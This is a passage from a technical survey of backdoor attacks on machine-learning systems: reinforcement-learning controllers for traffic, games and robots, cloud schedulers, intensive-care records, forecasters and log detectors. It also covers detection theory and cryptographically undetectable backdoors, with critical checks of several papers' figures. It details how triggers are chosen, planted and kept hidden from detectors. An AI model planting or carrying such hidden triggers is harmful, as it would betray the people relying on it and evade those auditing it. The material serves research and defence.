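S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair moves together. Suppose speed and gap have a correlation of 0.9, because faster cars keep longer gaps. A car whose speed and gap are both one standard deviation above average is at a distance of 1.03. A car whose speed is one standard deviation above average and whose gap is one below is at a distance of 4.47. Each value is equally ordinary in both cases, so a range check on each column would miss the unusual combination.

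The crash trigger's centre was at a distance of 8.8, and the congestion trigger's was at 15.48. For the congestion case, Wang and colleagues report that 99% of genuine states were within a distance of 26.98, so they consider the triggers stealthy.

These figures are probably squared distances. If m and S come from the genuine data, the squared distances average exactly three, the number of measurements. At most 3/26.98², or 0.4%, of the states could then lie beyond an unsquared distance of 26.98, but the limit is supposed to leave 1% beyond it. Both triggers are inside the limit either way, because squaring does not change the order, but they would lie at about three and five times the average squared distance. The check shows only that the triggers are less extreme than the most extreme 1% of ordinary traffic.

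A state can also be a small distance from the average and still be unlike any state that occurs. In traffic that alternates between crawling and flowing, the genuine states may form two clusters, and a state in the empty space between them would be close to the average.

Two detectors failed to separate the triggers from genuine states. Spectral Signatures, which had found most of the poisoned rows in *Tabdoor*, gave the trigger samples scores within the range of the genuine ones. Activation Clustering sorts samples into two groups by the activity they cause in the network's last hidden layer, then measures how cleanly the groups separate. The separation score was 0.75 with the trigger samples and 0.74 without them. This comparison is weak evidence because the score is an average, and the trigger samples, at 1% of the data, could hardly change it even if they stood out. Plots of the two groups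 are more informative, and they also showed the triggers mixed in with genuine samples. Both detectors need the training data.

### Triggers that a game produces by itself

Ashcraft and Karra used rewards to plant their in-distribution triggers. They described a Breakout example but did not run it. Their main experiment used a grid world in which an agent must find the gap in a river of lava to reach a goal. The agent reads a small grid of codes describing the squares in front of it.

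The world also contains a separate row of three lava squares. The trigger is present when this row forms a cross or a T with the river. During training, when the trigger was present, the agent earned a reward only by stepping into the lava there. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it. The trigger is semantic in a strong sense because it is a relation between objects and can appear in different places.

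In another experiment, four pursuers had to surround a target that moved at random. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer to stop one step short of success. The trigger state is in-distribution, but the backdoor is hardly hidden, because the trigger occurs whenever the pursuers are about to win and anyone watching a normal game would notice the fault.

In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of trigger on nine control tasks as a comparison for their own attack. With PPO, a common training algorithm, the trigger succeeded 96% of the time in balancing a pole on a cart, 50% of the time on a swinging two-link arm, and less than 2% of the time on three tasks with walking or running robots.

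The robots' failures probably stem more from the training method than from the triggers. An agent that can only push left or right will often try the attacker's action by chance and collect the reward for it. A walking robot chooses several joint forces at once from a continuous range, so it may almost never try the required combination. *Angel or Demon* (2026) describes this problem and the usual solution, which is to alter the recorded action as well as the state and reward.

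### Choosing the moment, the reading and the value

*TooBadRL* divides the design of a trigger into three decisions: when to start poisoning, which measurement to alter and what value to give it. If poisoning begins too early, the agent never learns its proper task, so Li and colleagues wait until a statistical test finds no further improvement between one group of performance checks and the next. They then use SHAP, which Severi and colleagues applied to malware features, to find the measurement that most influences the agent's actions. Finally, they start from the middle of that measurement's valid range and adjust the value in small steps until the agent is as likely as possible to choose the attacker's action.

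For the rest of training, the attacker writes this value into some of the states, sometimes forces the target action, and gives the agent a large reward whenever it takes that action. On the nine tasks, the attack succeeded 87% to 100% of the time with PPO and 54% to 74% of the time with A2C, another training algorithm.

The paper's summary figures are less reliable. Its introduction gives an attack success rate of 99.94% for the two-link arm, but this number combines attack success with normal performance and comes from a smaller experiment. The main results give a success rate of 94.78%. For one running robot, the paper reports an average success rate of 82.87% over three algorithms, although the three individual figures average 73.2%. A simpler earlier attack did slightly better on this robot, at 75.2%.

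The combined score depended heavily on the choice of trigger value. On a hopping robot, the calculated value scored 0.98 out of 1, the middle of the range 0.73, and the largest observed value 0.41. In tables, by contrast, models learned extreme values most easily. The largest value may have scored worst on the robot because an extreme reading often means the robot is about to fall, and the policy has already learned a strong response to that.

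As in *CatBack*, Li and colleagues calculate a change that already pushes the model towards the attacker's choice, so some of the success may come from evasion. They do not report how often a clean agent takes the target action when given the same altered readings.

The attacker also writes the value directly into the agent's observation without changing the other readings. In the pole task, the pole's angle could jump for one step while its speed of rotation stays the same. Every number would be within its range, but no real pole could move that way. The trigger is in-bounds, but the method doesn't ensure that it is in-distribution or give an outsider a way to produce it.

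Li and colleagues found that a defence designed to clean the agent's observations, by keeping only the kinds of variation present in clean ones, reduced the combined score by less than 6%. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, found that this defence also failed when the trigger was a missing tile in Breakout, and used the agent's internal activity instead.

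### Backdoors in agents with a safety limit

Some agents must learn to earn reward while keeping the total cost that the environment assigns to unsafe behaviour below a limit. In *Stop-and-Go* the backdoor makes the car fail at its task, but an agent with a safety limit can also finish its task dangerously, which an owner who monitors only the reward would not notice.

In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a semantic trigger on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering any of eight hazardous areas. The trigger was five vases arranged in a plus sign. In normal episodes, the vases stood in random places. An attacker could create this trigger by moving the vases, without tampering with the robot's sensors.

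The attacker first trains two reference policies, a safe one and another that ignores the cost. The backdoored policy learns from both. When the trigger is present, training pulls its action towards the unsafe policy's choice and pushes it away from the safe one's. When the trigger is absent, the roles are reversed. For continuous actions, the training error is

λ × (action − wanted action)² − (1 − λ) × (action − unwanted action)²

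Suppose λ is 0.8, and the safe policy would turn by 2 degrees and the unsafe one by 8. The error is smallest at (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2) / 0.6 = 10 degrees with the trigger and at 0 degrees without it. The push away from the unwanted action makes the backdoored policy overshoot both references. This fits Guo and colleagues' observation that the backdoored policy was often more cautious in normal episodes than the safe policy it had learned from.

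The researchers tested three types of robot, three ways of training the safe policy and five poisoning frequencies, from about one episode in 5 to one in 25. They set the cost limit at 25. An attack counted as effective if the average cost with the trigger exceeded both the limit and the normal cost. It counted as stealthy if the normal cost stayed within the limit and the trigger did not lower the reward. Forty of the 45 combinations met both conditions, and all five failures occurred at the two lowest poisoning frequencies.

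In one typical case, a simulated car's average cost rose from 22.8 to 45.3 when vases were placed in the trigger arrangement. A clean policy trained with the same safe algorithm had a cost of 22.6 with or without that arrangement, so the arrangement itself does not make the task more dangerous.

However, the pass marks are lenient because they don't account for random variation. One combination passed with an average cost of 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it. Costs varied between episodes by about 30, and each average came from 100 episodes, so the difference of 0.79 could easily be due to chance.

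### What the attacker has to control

Nearly all these attackers control the training process. Wang and colleagues' attacker supplies a finished controller, as does the one in *PNAct*. Ashcraft and Karra's attacker alters the training environment and its rewards. Li and colleagues describe an attacker with only partial influence over training, but their method requires monitoring the agent's progress, reading its network to calculate the trigger, and overriding its actions. The attacker in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) modifies a policy after training, which still requires access to the model.

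*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced these requirements considerably. The attacker only publishes a simulator, and the victim computes the rewards separately. Occasionally, the simulator shows the agent a triggered state. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator secretly carries out a normal action instead, so nothing bad happens. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps, which usually earns a poor reward. The agent learns that the attacker's action is the best response to the trigger. Once deployed, it actually carries out that action, because the simulator is no longer there to replace it. The researchers demonstrated this on a real wheeled robot, which accelerated at an intersection and crashed into another robot.

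A separate problem is that an attacker may control only part of the input in deployment. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that navigates with a camera and a laser distance sensor. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see but cannot control the 36 distance readings that arrive with each picture, so the same patch appears with different readings every time.

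Three earlier attacks, trained in a simulator and then tested on the real robot, succeeded 21%, 35% and 57% of the time against a PPO policy. The researchers' own method, which trains the policy on a family of varying patches, reached 83.5%. Training with a single fixed patch instead lowered the rate to 43.4%. The attacker still places only one printed patch on the floor in each test, so the improvement comes from varying the patches during training.

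Huang and colleagues blame the uncontrolled distance readings for the failures, but they did not test a robot without the distance sensor, so their experiments do not isolate that cause. Leaving out simulated changes in lighting and viewpoint also lowered the success rate, to 56.7%, so the move from simulated to real camera pictures matters too. Although they say their attacker can alter only a small share of the training data, their method retrains the policy directly towards the harmful action.

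The problem with their image triggers also applies to state vectors. In *Stop-and-Go*, the attacker chooses the leader's speed and can influence the gap, but the automated car chooses its own speed. The attack works well on the single-lane ring because the controller keeps a steady speed of about 4 m/s, which the attacker can predict. The backdoor produced only a weak acceleration on the two-lane ring, where the car was 0.7 m/s slower than the speed at the trigger's centre, and conditions would vary far more on real roads.

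### How often would ordinary states activate the backdoor?

A trigger made of plausible states could occur without an attacker. Several studies rule this out by definition. Rathbun and colleagues require that triggered states never occur naturally, and Guo and colleagues assume that normal and triggered states never overlap. A trigger that meets either condition cannot be in-distribution in Ashcraft and Karra's sense. Vyas and colleagues require conditions that are extremely rare naturally but that an attacker can create. Their trigger, a missing tile in Breakout, looks natural, but the game's rules make it practically impossible without an attacker.

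Wang and colleagues use natural states as triggers but do not report how often normal traffic enters the trigger regions. For the crash trigger, the rewards provide indirect evidence. In the comparison without an attack, the backdoored controller drove for three 400-second periods, probably without a crash, since a crash would have stopped all the traffic and cut the reward sharply. But if accidental crashes happened independently at a constant rate, 1,200 seconds without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one crash every 400 seconds.

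Even a tiny trigger region could matter in a product that many people use. If a controller makes one decision per second and one normal state in 100,000 falls in the region, a single car would encounter the trigger about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars would encounter it 36 times an hour, and the manufacturer would soon start looking for the cause.

The attacker could make the region smaller, but would then have to steer the system more precisely, even though some of the readings are outside their control. Li and colleagues added noise while calculating the trigger value, not to the readings of the finished agent, so their test does not settle how large this problem is. None of these studies maps the region in which the backdoor actually responds, though in a simulator this would only require running the controller on a grid of states around the trigger's centre.

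The crash trigger, a slow car a short distance ahead, is especially awkward for an attacker. It is an ordinary hazard in city traffic that any driver could create by braking suddenly, and a careful safety tester would set it up deliberately. The congestion trigger is less likely to attract attention, because an unnecessary slowdown on a busy road looks like normal traffic.

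## Experiments on triggers spread over time

The crash trigger in *Stop-and-Go* fits into one state vector, so a tester who sets up the right state will see the backdoor activate. Other triggers exist only across several records. The traffic-light trigger, for example, is a queue that shrinks and then grows, so the readings 12, 7, 14 activate the backdoor but 7, 12, 14 do not. A range check or an outlier score that treats each reading separately gives the same result for both orders.

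Forecasting models can learn such triggers because they receive several readings at once. Models that receive one reading at a time need a memory, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network with internal values that it partly keeps and partly updates at every step. For the queue trigger, the memory must hold the last reading and whether the queue has just shrunk by enough. To keep the backdoor active for a while, it must also hold how long ago the trigger occurred. A classifier that receives only totals for a time window, like the one Severi and colleagues attacked, cannot learn a trigger that depends on the order of events within the window, because the totals do not contain that order.

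### Inequalities between job sizes

Yu and colleagues attacked a scheduler that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud data centre. For each job, the scheduler receives the job's type and size and the waiting times at nine of the machines. It uses an LSTM to take earlier jobs into account. The trigger is a pattern in the sizes of successive jobs, which customers can choose.

The paper's introductory example uses four successive values, d1 to d4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trigger is present if all of these hold:

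- d1 − d2 < 0.01
- d2 − d3 > 0.4
- if d3 − d4 < −0.1, then d4 − d2 > −0.35; otherwise, d4 − d1 < 0.1

The paper defines conditions on the index pairs (3,4) and (4,2), but its formula instead uses conditions on (1,3) and (2,4), which the paper never defines. The version above assumes that the definitions are right. Under that version, the paper's example sequence, 0.42, 0.47, 0.05, 0.17, passes every test.

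| Condition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| d1 − d2 < 0.01 | 0.42 − 0.47 = −0.05 | true |
| d2 − d3 > 0.4 | 0.47 − 0.05 = 0.42 | true |
| d3 − d4 < −0.1 | 0.05 − 0.17 = −0.12 | true, so the "then" part applies |
| d4 − d2 > −0.35 | 0.17 − 0.47 = −0.30 | true |

These values come from a longer series that starts 0.21, 0.83, 0.42, 0.47. The first four values also satisfy the first two conditions, but d3 − d4 is only −0.05, so the "otherwise" part applies. They fail that part because d4 − d1 is 0.26, which is too large. The model has to learn to tell such near misses from the real trigger.

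In the experiments, job sizes averaged 200 million instructions with a standard deviation of 20 million. One of the four triggers is a sequence of four job sizes that falls very slightly, rises by 90 to 100 million, falls by 12 to 25 million, and ends 70 to 79 million above the first, such as 156.8, 154, 246 and 229 million. A rise of 90 million requires at least one job to be 45 million or more from the average, but about one job in 40 is that far away anyway. If job sizes are independent, as in the simulation, the complete trigger would occur by chance about once in 70 million jobs, or every six weeks at 20 jobs a second. Real customers often submit similar batches repeatedly, so the real rate could be very different.

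### A reward turned upside down for a few steps

The scheduler's reward for a job is the job's running time divided by the time from its arrival to its completion. A job that runs for 0.1 seconds and starts at once gives a reward of 1. If it first waits 0.3 seconds, the reward is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Right after a trigger occurs in training, the attacker replaces the reward r with 1 − r for a fixed number of steps. The job that starts at once now gives 0 and the delayed job gives 0.75, so the scheduler learns to prefer long queues for a while after the trigger.

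In the main experiments, this period lasted between three and seven steps. Response times then soon returned to normal, so an operator would see only a brief slowdown. Yu and colleagues kept both the trigger and its effect to ten steps or fewer because an LSTM needs more neurons and longer training to retain information over more steps. The trigger with an "if … then … else" was the hardest to learn. It had the lowest success rate, 91% at the slowest arrival rate, and training converged faster with a larger LSTM.

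The paper's abstract reports an average clean accuracy of 97.8% and an average attack success rate of 97.5%, but the individual results, for four triggers at five arrival rates, average 97.5% clean accuracy and 97.8% attack success. How the researchers defined the two measures matters more than this swap. Clean accuracy is the backdoored scheduler's performance as a percentage of a clean scheduler's. An attack counts as a success if performance falls when the trigger is present, and the paper sets no minimum for the fall. It also does not report how often a clean scheduler's performance falls on the same jobs.

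The attacker in this scenario trains the scheduler for the victim and later sends it jobs as a customer. Yu and colleagues wrote the trigger sizes directly into the job data, so they did not test what happens when other customers' jobs arrive between the attacker's. If the attacker submits half of all jobs and the order is random, there is a one in eight chance that the three jobs after the attacker's first are also the attacker's. If the attacker submits a tenth of all jobs, the chance is one in 1,000. Sending the jobs in a quick burst would improve those odds but would also be easier to notice.

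### An opponent's moves

A player's movements in a game can serve as a trigger. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, trained simulated two-legged and four-legged players to race, block or wrestle one another. The trigger was the opponent standing still, usually at the start of the game, and the backdoor made the victim lose.

Since an LSTM's memory of the trigger fades, the victim has to lose quickly. The researchers first trained a separate policy to collect as little of the normal reward as possible, with a fixed penalty for every step. In the two-legged race, this policy lost after 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for a player that did nothing. They then recorded games in which a simple program switched from a winning policy to the losing one whenever the opponent played the trigger, and trained an LSTM to imitate the recorded moves. The program received a signal when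 the trigger was active, but the LSTM had to detect it from the opponent's movements.

| Game | Victim's wins, without / with trigger | Victim's losses, without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged race | 49.9% / 23.8% | 45.0% / 73.8% |
| Two-legged race | 47.1% / 9.9% | 52.2% / 20.8% |
| Blocking | 49.9% / 17.0% | 50.1% / 83.0% |
| Sumo wrestling | 28.1% / 10.9% | 29.7% / 34.4% |

The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. The paper also states that the victim's losses rose correspondingly, by 4% to 33%, but this is wrong for the two-legged race, where losses fell by 31 points because 69% of the triggered games were ties. An attacker would have won that race more often without the trigger.

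*BACKDOORL* does not test how a clean player fares against an opponent who pauses. In a race, a pause should help the other player, so it is unlikely to explain the victim's drop in wins. In sumo, it might explain some of the drop, because a match without contact is a tie.

The attack worked better with longer pauses. In the four-legged race, the victim won 41% of games after a 5-step pause, 17% after 30 steps and 5% after 100. The backdoor also needed far more poisoning than backdoors in tabular data. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the victim won 44% of triggered games, hardly fewer than without the trigger. Lowering its win rate to 26% took a poisoning rate of 40%.

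Anyone who knows the trigger can use it, not only the person who planted it. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) gives the opponent a small network that decides when to play the trigger moves. Training rewards this network for the opponent's gains and penalises it for the share of time spent on trigger moves, because an observer might notice them.

### Two days in intensive care

Health records pose the problems of both tabular and time-series data. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) used the records of 21,139 intensive-care patients. Each record is a grid of 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, over 48 hours. The model uses the record to predict whether the patient will die in hospital.

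Adding random noise to such a record would make a patient's height change from hour to hour. To avoid this, the researchers calculated a 48 × 48 covariance matrix for each measurement, which describes how its values at any two hours vary together, and drew a random series from a distribution with that covariance. Heights at different hours are almost perfectly correlated, so the height series adds about the same amount at every hour, while the blood pressure series can rise and fall. The attacker shrinks each of the 17 series to a Mahalanobis distance of 2, the same measure that *Stop-and-Go* uses for unusual states, and adds the same 17 to every poisoned record. A typical patient's series is about √48 ≈ 6.9 from the average, so the change is small compared with the differences between patients. About 57% of the cells are empty, and the attacker leaves them empty.

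The researchers added the trigger to records of patients who had survived and changed the label to "died". With 5% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average across three kinds of model, and accuracy on unaltered records hardly changed. Attacks in the opposite direction, which hide patients at risk, gave similar results.

The altered values preserve correlations over time but not between measurements, because the researchers sampled each series separately. A trigger might therefore raise heart rate and lower temperature in a combination a doctor would find odd. The researchers considered using a single covariance matrix for all 816 cells but thought they could not estimate it reliably.

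This trigger is spread over time but doesn't depend much on order. Logistic regression, which has no memory and only adds up weighted inputs, was easier to backdoor than the LSTM. The models may have responded to many small shifts that all pushed the prediction in the same direction. As with CatBack's calculated change, a person reading a record couldn't tell whether it meets the condition.

### Missing values as a trigger

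In a follow-up, *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) mostly kept the measurements unchanged but altered which ones were missing. Hospital software usually fills an empty cell with the last known value, or with a standard value if there is no earlier one. It also keeps a second grid, called a mask, with a 1 for each measured cell and a 0 for each filled-in cell. Many models take the mask as an extra input because it improves their predictions.

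The trigger is a specific mask. Where it has a 0 and the patient's record has a measurement, the attacker deletes the measurement. Where it has a 1 and the cell is empty, the attacker enters the value that the software would have filled in anyway, so the model receives the same number and only the record's mask changes.

A random mask would look strange, because staff measure some things every hour and others only once. The researchers therefore trained a variational autoencoder on real masks and used it to generate the trigger. This type of neural network learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data.

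The attack needed much less poisoning than the earlier one. Against a simple regression model, it succeeded 98% of the time with 0.4% of the training records poisoned, while the earlier attack's added series needed 3%. The mask is the same in every poisoned record, whereas the earlier trigger affected only the cells that contained measurements.

When the attacker wanted the model to miss deaths, relabelling 5% of all training records also made predictions for ordinary patients noticeably worse. Only 13.5% of the records were of patients who died, so the attack labelled more than a third of the deaths as survivals. Relabelling 2% of the records did little damage.

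The researchers also made the trigger selective. They poisoned only the records of patients who weighed more than 80 kg, but the backdoor at first affected lighter patients too. They then added the missing-value mask to some lighter patients' records and left those labels correct, after which the trigger worked mainly on the heavier group. The full condition combined a missing-value pattern with a body weight above 80 kg, much as *Jigsaw Puzzle* combined a trigger with the traits of a malware family.

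As evidence of stealth, Joe and colleagues showed that generated masks resembled real ones about as closely as real ones resembled each other. However, a simple count of identical masks would find the poisoned records, because four in every thousand training records carry the exact trigger mask, and two real patients will hardly ever share the same 816-cell mask. An attacker could vary the mask slightly between records, but the researchers did not test whether an approximate mask still works. A model that does not receive the mask is much harder to attack in this way.

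### Forecasts

A forecasting model learns from what happened next in the series, so there are no separate labels for an attacker to change. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore plants both the trigger and the false future in the training series. The main data came from California road sensors that report every five minutes, and the models used one hour of readings to predict the next. The attacker writes a four-step trigger into some of the sensors' readings and replaces the following seven steps with a chosen shape, such as a rise and fall. The trained model should then predict that shape when the trigger appears.

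The attacker can only edit the data. A neural network calculates each trigger from the readings just before it, so the trigger fits the local traffic and the attacker could produce it in real time. The trigger can change readings by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and the false future values can differ from the real ones by at most 0.4. A forecast could therefore be wrong by enough to matter to a traffic-light system, but the attacker cannot make the model predict a jam when there is no sign of one.

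Lin and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 3% of time steps in 30% of the sensors. The 3% includes only the starting points, each of which leads to 11 altered steps. If the altered stretches do not overlap, they cover a third of the time series for the attacked sensors, or about a tenth of all the training data.

On one of the traffic datasets, the backdoored models matched the attacker's pattern when triggered about as closely as they otherwise predicted real traffic, with average errors of 17.5 and 18.2. Clean models' forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by 35.6. Using a single random trigger every time reduced this difference to 22.0, so much of the reduction comes from repeating the false pattern, and the calculated trigger adds the rest. On most of the datasets, two anomaly detectors trained on clean data were little better than chance at finding the altered stretches.

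Longer forecasts are harder to control. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, repeated the attack on forecasts of 96 steps or more and found that it barely changed them. Their own attack splits the trigger between variables and places each piece where its influence should be greatest. If temperature affects electricity demand several hours later, the piece in the temperature series goes several hours before the false demand. They steered forecasts up to 720 steps long, although less closely than short ones. Unlike the earlier attack, theirs requires the attacker to run the whole training process.

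Forecasting attacks leave the false future in the data, where anyone can find it, a weakness that attacks on labels lack. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the planted futures within each attacked series. Their shapes had a correlation of 1.000 with one another, while clean stretches from the same time of day were almost uncorrelated in the traffic and weather data. A search for such repetition found 99.8% of the attacked series without any knowledge of the trigger. The attacker can vary the individual shapes, but the model learns their average, so the shapes must still share some departure from normal.

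### System logs

System logs should suit order-based triggers well because they are lists of events, such as logins and file transfers, most of which are harmless alone. However, *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (Cheng and Yuan, 2024) appears to report the only backdoor experiment on system logs as of 2026.

Cheng and Yuan attacked detectors trained only on normal logs. An LSTM turns a sequence of 40 log entries into a point, and training pulls the points for normal sequences towards a common centre. The detector reports any sequence whose point lies too far from that centre. The training data contains no examples of attacks for the attacker to mislabel, so the backdoor has to come from normal entries alone.

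The attacker picks 50 normal sequences and makes 200 copies of each. In every copy, the attacker replaces six of the 40 entries with other normal entries and leaves the remaining 34 unchanged. From these copies, the model learns that the six positions hardly matter when the other 34 entries surround them. Two additional training goals pull the copies towards the centre and keep them close to their originals. After deployment, the attacker puts malicious entries into the six positions. The trigger is the 34 unchanged entries, which are all normal, so the 10,000 altered sequences, a tenth of the training data, contain nothing abnormal.

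Cheng and Yuan tested the backdoor on logs from two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Thunderbird. They built the triggered sequences directly and did not examine how an attacker would produce them on a live machine. The attacker would have to produce 34 particular entries in the right positions while other programs write to the same log. The attacker also has to train the detector.

Some log detectors could not learn a backdoor trigger based purely on the order of events. *NLLog* (2026) describes a detector that uses the frequency and mix of events but not their order. It therefore also cannot detect real attacks that consist of harmless events in a harmful order, which the paper explicitly excludes from its scope.

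### How long the attacker needs control

The experiments differ greatly in what the attacker must do before and after training.

| Experiment | Control during training | Control when using the trigger | Length of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud scheduler | whole process, including rewards | sizes of successive jobs | 4 to 6 jobs |
| Two-player games | whole process | the opponent's own moves | 5 to 100 steps |
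| Health records, altered values | up to 5% of records, with labels | all recorded values | 48 hours |
| Health records, missing values | 0.4% to 5% of records, with labels | which values are missing | 48 hours |
| Short forecasts | training data only | readings from up to 30% of sensors | 4 steps (20 minutes for traffic) |
| Long forecasts | whole process | readings of two variables | 14 steps in each |
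| System logs | whole process | entries around the malicious ones | 40 entries |

The scheduler's customer and the game player can both create the trigger by using the system normally, but they need full control of training. Attackers who only poison data don't need that control, but the trigger is harder for them to create. On the largest traffic network, 30% of the sensors is more than 100 devices, and an attacker would have to falsify their readings together or break into the system that collects them.

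An attacker can sometimes insert a trigger that spans a long period with only brief access. Someone who can edit a stored health record can write 48 hours of altered values in a moment, just before the model makes its prediction. A nurse trying to produce the missing-value trigger by skipping and adding measurements would have to follow the pattern for two days, and one unplanned blood-pressure reading by a colleague would change it.

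## What theory says about finding a backdoor

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, but a defender has to look for it among all the conditions the data could contain.

### Counting the candidates

A made-up table illustrates the size of the search. It has a million rows and 50 independent columns, each with ten equally likely values. There are 19,600 ways to choose three columns and 1,000 ways to fill them, which gives about 20 million three-value combinations. Each occurs in 1,000 rows on average. For eight columns, there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations, and each occurs in 0.01 rows on average.

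Almost all possible eight-value combinations therefore never occur, and almost all of those that do occur appear only once. Each row contains 537 million eight-value combinations. A defender who treated rare combinations as suspicious would have to suspect every row, so rarity alone cannot identify a trigger.

Repetition is a better clue, at least in this artificial table. The same eight values would almost never appear together in eight or more rows by chance, so an eight-value trigger planted in 1,000 rows would stand out. In real tables, correlations weaken this clue. They leave the averages unchanged but distribute the rows unevenly, so some combinations fill a large part of the table and others cannot occur at all. A thousand rows that share eight values could come from a planted trigger, but also from a popular loan product or a program that contacts its update server every hour.

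In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of values. The artificial table, by contrast, allows 10⁵⁰ different rows. The theorem does not rule out detectors for particular situations, but these must make some assumption about the attacker, even if it is unstated.

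### Planted patterns and natural ones

The same difficulty appears without any counting. Suppose two banks have identical loan tables. At one bank, customers with the three values of the "car repair" trigger repaid their loans, while at the other, an attacker invented those rows. Both banks train the same model, so no algorithm that receives only the table and the model can tell which bank has the backdoor. To find out, someone has to check whether the borrowers exist or who supplied the rows. For a traffic classifier, the equivalent evidence would be which computer sent the connections and what it was doing at the time.

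In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument about images. They define a feature as any function that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, which is also how Gu and colleagues defined a trigger. After they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels, a hat pushed the model's predictions for other pictures towards "cat". They also found that, with unmodified training data, adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the model predict "tennis ball". Both the planted trigger (the hat) and the accidental one (the ball) are features that strongly influence the model.

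Every defence therefore depends on an assumption. Spectral Signatures assumes that poisoned examples look unusual inside the model, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small change. Other defences assume that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean examples, which need not be true when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to violate it.

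Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with a certain feature when k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose 100 loans share a combination of values. If the score is 1.0 when the training set contains 50 of them and 1.1 when it contains 51, the combination's strength at 50 is 0.1. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. The reasoning is that a model trained without poisoned examples does badly on the attacker's task and a model trained on all of them does well, so somewhere in between, adding one more example must help a lot.

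The resulting detector works in four steps:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the training data. The researchers trained 100,000 for each experiment.
2. For each example, fit a formula that predicts the models' score on it by adding up a weight for every training example present.
3. Search for groups of examples that raise one another's scores the most. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm starts from random groups and swaps examples in and out while the total improves.
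4. Remove the examples that most often end up in these groups, usually 10% of the data.

If the assumption about strength and the formula in the second step are both accurate enough, an exact search provably finds the poisoned examples. The assumption at first failed in one of eight experiments because each random half of the data contained so many poisoned pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but the researchers could diagnose it only because they knew which pictures they had poisoned.

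The method removes its highest-scoring rows whether or not anyone has poisoned the table. In a bank's clean table, these might be a small group of genuine borrowers with unusual but predictable finances. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger anyway. That is a good reason to examine the feature, but not necessarily to delete the borrowers' rows. The weights also take up a lot of space because there is one for every pair of examples, or about 350 billion for the 588,892 Lending Club loans.

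A better training algorithm may not remove the need to find the poisoned rows. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is equivalent to finding and deleting the corrupted training examples. It also shows that a learning problem's vulnerability depends on its memorization capacity, which is determined by the data, the type of model and the changes an attacker may make. A trigger that works on one table may therefore be impossible to plant in another.

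### A backdoor that only its maker can use

An attacker who builds the model can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly than one who only supplies data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

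Their construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that proves who approved a message. Producing a valid signature requires a secret key, but anyone can check one with a public key. The backdoored model treats each input as three parts: some content w, one bit y for the desired decision, and a string σ that might be a signature. It then follows this rule:

- if σ is a valid signature of w and y, return decision y;
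- otherwise, return what the original model would return.

To activate the backdoor, the company signs the applicant's details together with the decision "approve" and writes the signature into the digits reserved for it. If the signature has n bits, at most n + 1 bits of the application change.

The meaning of "undetectable" depends on what the defender can access. A defender with query access can submit any input and observe the output. A backdoor is undetectable to this defender if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from the original with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. The signature backdoor meets this standard because finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that secure signatures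 exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A defender with full access can also read the model's weights and may notice that the model contains a signature check, so this construction is not undetectable with full access. The defender still cannot find an input that activates the signature backdoor. Ordinary retraining may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged.

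The theorem does not show that a semantic trigger, such as a combination of three ordinary values, is undetectable. Its backdoor uses a signature check, which tests whether some digits satisfy an equation, and those digits don't describe the borrower or the traffic. A signature check also limits who can use the backdoor. Someone who has seen a thousand signed applications still cannot produce a new one, whereas anyone who learns of the "car repair" trigger can apply for a suitable loan.

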